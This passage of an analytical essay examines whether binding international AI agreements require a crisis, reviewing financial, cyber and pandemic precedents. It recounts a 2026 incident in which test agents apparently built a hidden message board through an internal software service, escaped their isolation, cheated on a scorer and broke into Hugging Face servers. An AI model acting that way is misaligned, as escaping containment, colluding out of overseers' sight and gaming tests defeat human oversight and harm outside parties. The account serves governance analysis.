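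But members would then have to trust the supplier not to cut them off for other reasons. Suppose a country values access at 6 units and must give up 4 to meet the standards. It expects to gain by joining only if it thinks access is more than two-thirds likely to last. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 will have lowered many governments' estimates of that chance. A country could protect itself by keeping a copy of the model in its own data centre, but it could then go on using the copy after breaking the agreement.

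## Whether binding agreement has to wait for a crisis

The United States and China show little sign of accepting certification or conditional access, and some writers expect that only a disaster will change that. The Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* makes the fullest case for this view. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, but they want governments to prepare for one, because unprepared governments are likely to write bad rules in a panic.

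### The crisis thesis

Their argument has five steps:

1. The states and companies that matter most gain more by pressing ahead than by accepting joint limits.
2. Better summits and clearer principles cannot change this.
3. A crisis can, because it makes inaction cost more than cooperation, speeds up decisions and weakens vetoes.
4. History supports this, since lasting international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone.
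5. The opportunity soon passes, so whoever has prepared will shape the result.

Wilkinson and colleagues add that regulators are short of money. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement its AI Act, while one industry estimate put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because a regulator needs skilled staff and access to models, not hundreds of data centres.

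Chesterman makes the stronger historical claim that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. He traces the International Atomic Energy Agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of Ypres. In his earlier Just Security essay, he allowed for the alternative of changing the incentives of states and companies first.

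### What three crises left behind

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit every major economy at once and wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value. Governments could respond quickly because they already had central banks, finance ministries and the G20. They turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, and bank supervisors agreed on Basel III, which raised the capital banks must hold. Poorer countries also suffered but had little say in the remedies.

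This is the most successful of the three cases that Wilkinson and colleagues study, yet it produced no treaty. Neither the Financial Stability Board nor the Basel Committee can bind a state. Their standards take effect when national authorities write them into their own rules, as most large financial centres have done with Basel III.

In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. A researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a domain name. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of such attacks.

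WannaCry changed little internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of an institution with authority over the problem. They also credit the attack with clarifying what states may not do in cyberspace, but they acknowledge in a note that UN experts had developed those norms by 2015, before the attack.

COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Governments still acted separately and blamed one another, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the disputed origin of the virus, distrust of experts and a weak World Health Organization (WHO). The Pandemic Agreement of 2025 left important matters, including fair access to vaccines, unsettled or non-binding. States did amend the binding International Health Regulations in 2024, but the United States rejected the changes a year later.

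COVID-19 also shows the limits of preparation. The WHO had existed since 1948, and its members were legally required to report dangerous outbreaks long before 2019. But neither the organisation nor the requirement helped much once governments stopped trusting the WHO and one another.

Wilkinson and colleagues infer from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all major powers equally, it falls in a field with trusted experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. The cases also give conflicting evidence about scale. The financial crisis suggests that the harm must be widespread, but WannaCry suggests that narrow technical failures are easier to handle.

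### Preparing to react

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft treaties now, in separable parts, with agreed limits on unacceptable risks. Under their proposals, AI safety institutes would have formal roles in a crisis. Governments would have emergency powers that take effect under conditions defined in advance and remain subject to the courts. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms into their systems. Allied institutes would form rapid-response teams, and officials would set up private channels and rehearse with simulated crises.

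Leicht had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. He would focus most work on international governance on the reaction once powerful AI arrives, rather than on reaching agreement beforehand. He expects many small openings, such as a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen, the spread of advanced AI to rogue actors, or mass migration after an economic upheaval. Political leaders would then negotiate late at night with hastily assembled advisers and need narrow measures that they could adopt separately.

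Leicht wants researchers to write such measures now, in the language of the ministries that would use them, and to brief countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He acknowledges that rushed diplomacy can go badly, and gives the Treaty of Versailles as an example of anger overriding expert advice. His preferred model is the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme, which was narrow and had American, Chinese and Russian support, though the United States left it in 2018.

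These examples are better evidence that preparation helps than that a disaster is necessary. Negotiators concluded the Iran deal before Iran had a bomb, and Britain signed the Washington Naval Treaty because it could no longer afford the naval arms race. Wilkinson and colleagues' own example of a treaty drafted in advance is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down certain refrigerant gases. The amendment's supporters had an American-led text ready for years and did not need a sudden disaster to get it adopted.

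### Agreements that came before a disaster

States have sometimes acted even earlier. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit before any state had stationed one there. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before such weapons had become common in war. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 responded to scientific evidence of a growing danger, not to mass casualties, and Chesterman himself cites it as a case of swift action.

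The Outer Space Treaty came five years after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the International Atomic Energy Agency came twelve years after Hiroshima. A defender of the crisis thesis could still argue that the missile crisis made the treaty possible, but if gaps this long count, almost every agreement follows a crisis.

The early bans are weaker evidence for frontier AI than they seem, because most of them asked states to give up things they did not much want. Bans agreed in advance have worked less well for weapons that states valued, and governments value frontier models at least as much. In 1899 several European powers renounced shells designed to spread poison gas, but their armies used gas on a large scale from 1915. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme in breach of it.

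Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the same convention as the laser ban. On 21 November 2026 states agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028 but did not commit to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists say some armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently. The prospect of harm, and perhaps harm itself, has not been enough to produce a binding agreement.

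Even terrible accidents can lead to little binding agreement. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents nine years later, but few states have ratified it. Chesterman cites climate change as a slower example, as do Wilkinson and colleagues.

Anyone who only traces successful institutions back to their origins will tend to miss these failures. Suppose 100 international problems arise, 80 of them involve a crisis, and states create an institution for one in ten of the problems with a crisis and one in ten of those without. Eight of the ten institutions would then follow a crisis, even though the crises made no difference.

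Wilkinson and colleagues reduce this bias by including COVID-19. But all three of their main cases are crises, so the cases cannot show what states would have done without one. Together with the counterexamples, the evidence supports the weaker claim that a crisis sometimes helps states accept limits on things they value.

### Would a first crisis leave time?

Of the good precedents, the response to Chernobyl was the fastest. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later states adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, so negotiators had texts to work from. Writing a similar draft for AI incidents, including a duty to notify foreign victims, would be a low-effort way to prepare.

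Five months would be far too long if an engineered pathogen were spreading or an AI system had escaped its developer's control. Suppose that each serious AI incident has a 10 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm, a 30 per cent chance of leading to effective rules, and a 60 per cent chance of changing nothing. Effective rules would then have a 75 per cent chance of arriving before irreversible harm.

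If better preparation raised the chance of effective rules after each incident from 30 to 50 per cent, the rules would have an 83 per cent chance of arriving before irreversible harm. If safeguards instead halved the chance of irreversible harm, the figure would be 86 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why preparing to react cannot replace prevention, since even the better-prepared world would have a one in six chance of suffering irreversible harm first.

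### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how little time there might be. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had already discovered during training in May that they could leave messages in Artifactory and get online through it.

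An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. When the service went down on 5 July, the people who dealt with the outage did not understand its significance, so they rebuilt the service and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these were among several warning signs the company missed or failed to act on.

By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Of the tasks that agents discussed on it, 93 per cent were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

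The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the required answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Agents found exposed login credentials on 10 July. Over the next few days they used the credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the company announced its role two days later.

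About 700 agents were attacking less than three days after the first message on the main board. OpenAI took eight more days to notice. No intergovernmental body could have intervened in time, so only the developer's own safeguards could have prevented the attack.

Even the independent account depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company set the dates under review and could remove non-public information, and the investigators spent only six days on its premises. METR took no payment, although it accepted free computing credits. It stands by its findings but says it made some drafting decisions partly out of concern that other companies might be discouraged from inviting outsiders. After a more serious incident, governments would need investigators who did not rely on companies' goodwill for future access.

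### What followed by late November

The table lists the main international steps around the incident. The third column shows whether each came before or after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Under way before 21 July? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | UN scientific panel's preliminary report | Yes, complete | No |
| 6–7 July | First UN Global Dialogue | Yes, complete | No |
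| 16 July (reported) | Agreement signed on a global AI organisation | Yes | Possibly, for states that join |
| 2 August | European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Yes, under a 2024 law | Yes |
| 21 September | UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident | The panel was, the brief was not | No |
| 21 September | Twenty-two leaders' call for control of frontier AI | Not publicly | No |
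| 23 September | UN Security Council briefing on frontier AI | Not publicly | No |
| Late September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two had held talks in 2024 | No |
| 21 November | Autonomous weapons talks extended to 2028 | Yes, since 2014 | No |
| 25 November | UN committee vote on AI governance | The committee meets every autumn | No |

*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) recounts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives at the July dialogue, including a fund for AI and a pledge on child safety. The signing reported in China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) came almost a year after China's premier proposed such a body. Neither the UN initiatives nor the signing can have been a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

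The start of the Commission's enforcement powers is the only step that clearly binds frontier developers, and EU lawmakers had fixed its date two years earlier. All the new international steps after 21 July were voluntary or advisory. The White House's domestic accord was voluntary too.

The Hugging Face incident clearly prompted the UN panel's brief, which is about the incident. It also led OpenAI to search its past test runs, and the company found the Medicare break-in that prompted Australia's planned rules. Australia may therefore end up with binding law partly because of the Hugging Face incident, although that would be national law.

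The timing of the other steps is weak evidence of what caused them. World leaders gather at the UN every September, and Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems that year. In July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the US and China as drifting apart, so their agreement to talk in September looks like a change of direction. Trade negotiations between the same officials may explain that change just as well.

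The American government had begun to act before the break-in. Chesterman notes that concern about hacking after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already changing the government's approach by mid-2026, and in June it restricted two of the company's models. A government can apparently respond to a model's capabilities without waiting for a disaster. But this response consisted of a voluntary testing scheme and a short-lived export order, and neither required American developers to contain their agents during tests in the United States.

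The lack of a treaty by late November does not refute the crisis thesis. The incident did modest damage, and both companies were American, so it did not meet Wilkinson and colleagues' condition that a crisis harm the major powers equally. Only four months had passed, whereas Basel III took about two years from the worst of the financial crisis. The sequence does show that a well-documented warning, which OpenAI itself called a "warning shot", did not quickly lead to new binding international rules.

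The thesis is hard to test because its supporters have not said how large a crisis must be, so they can say that any incident not followed by rules was too small. Wilkinson and colleagues ask governments to define in advance what would trigger emergency powers. They could also state in advance how much harm, and to which countries, they expect would be enough to bring about a binding agreement.
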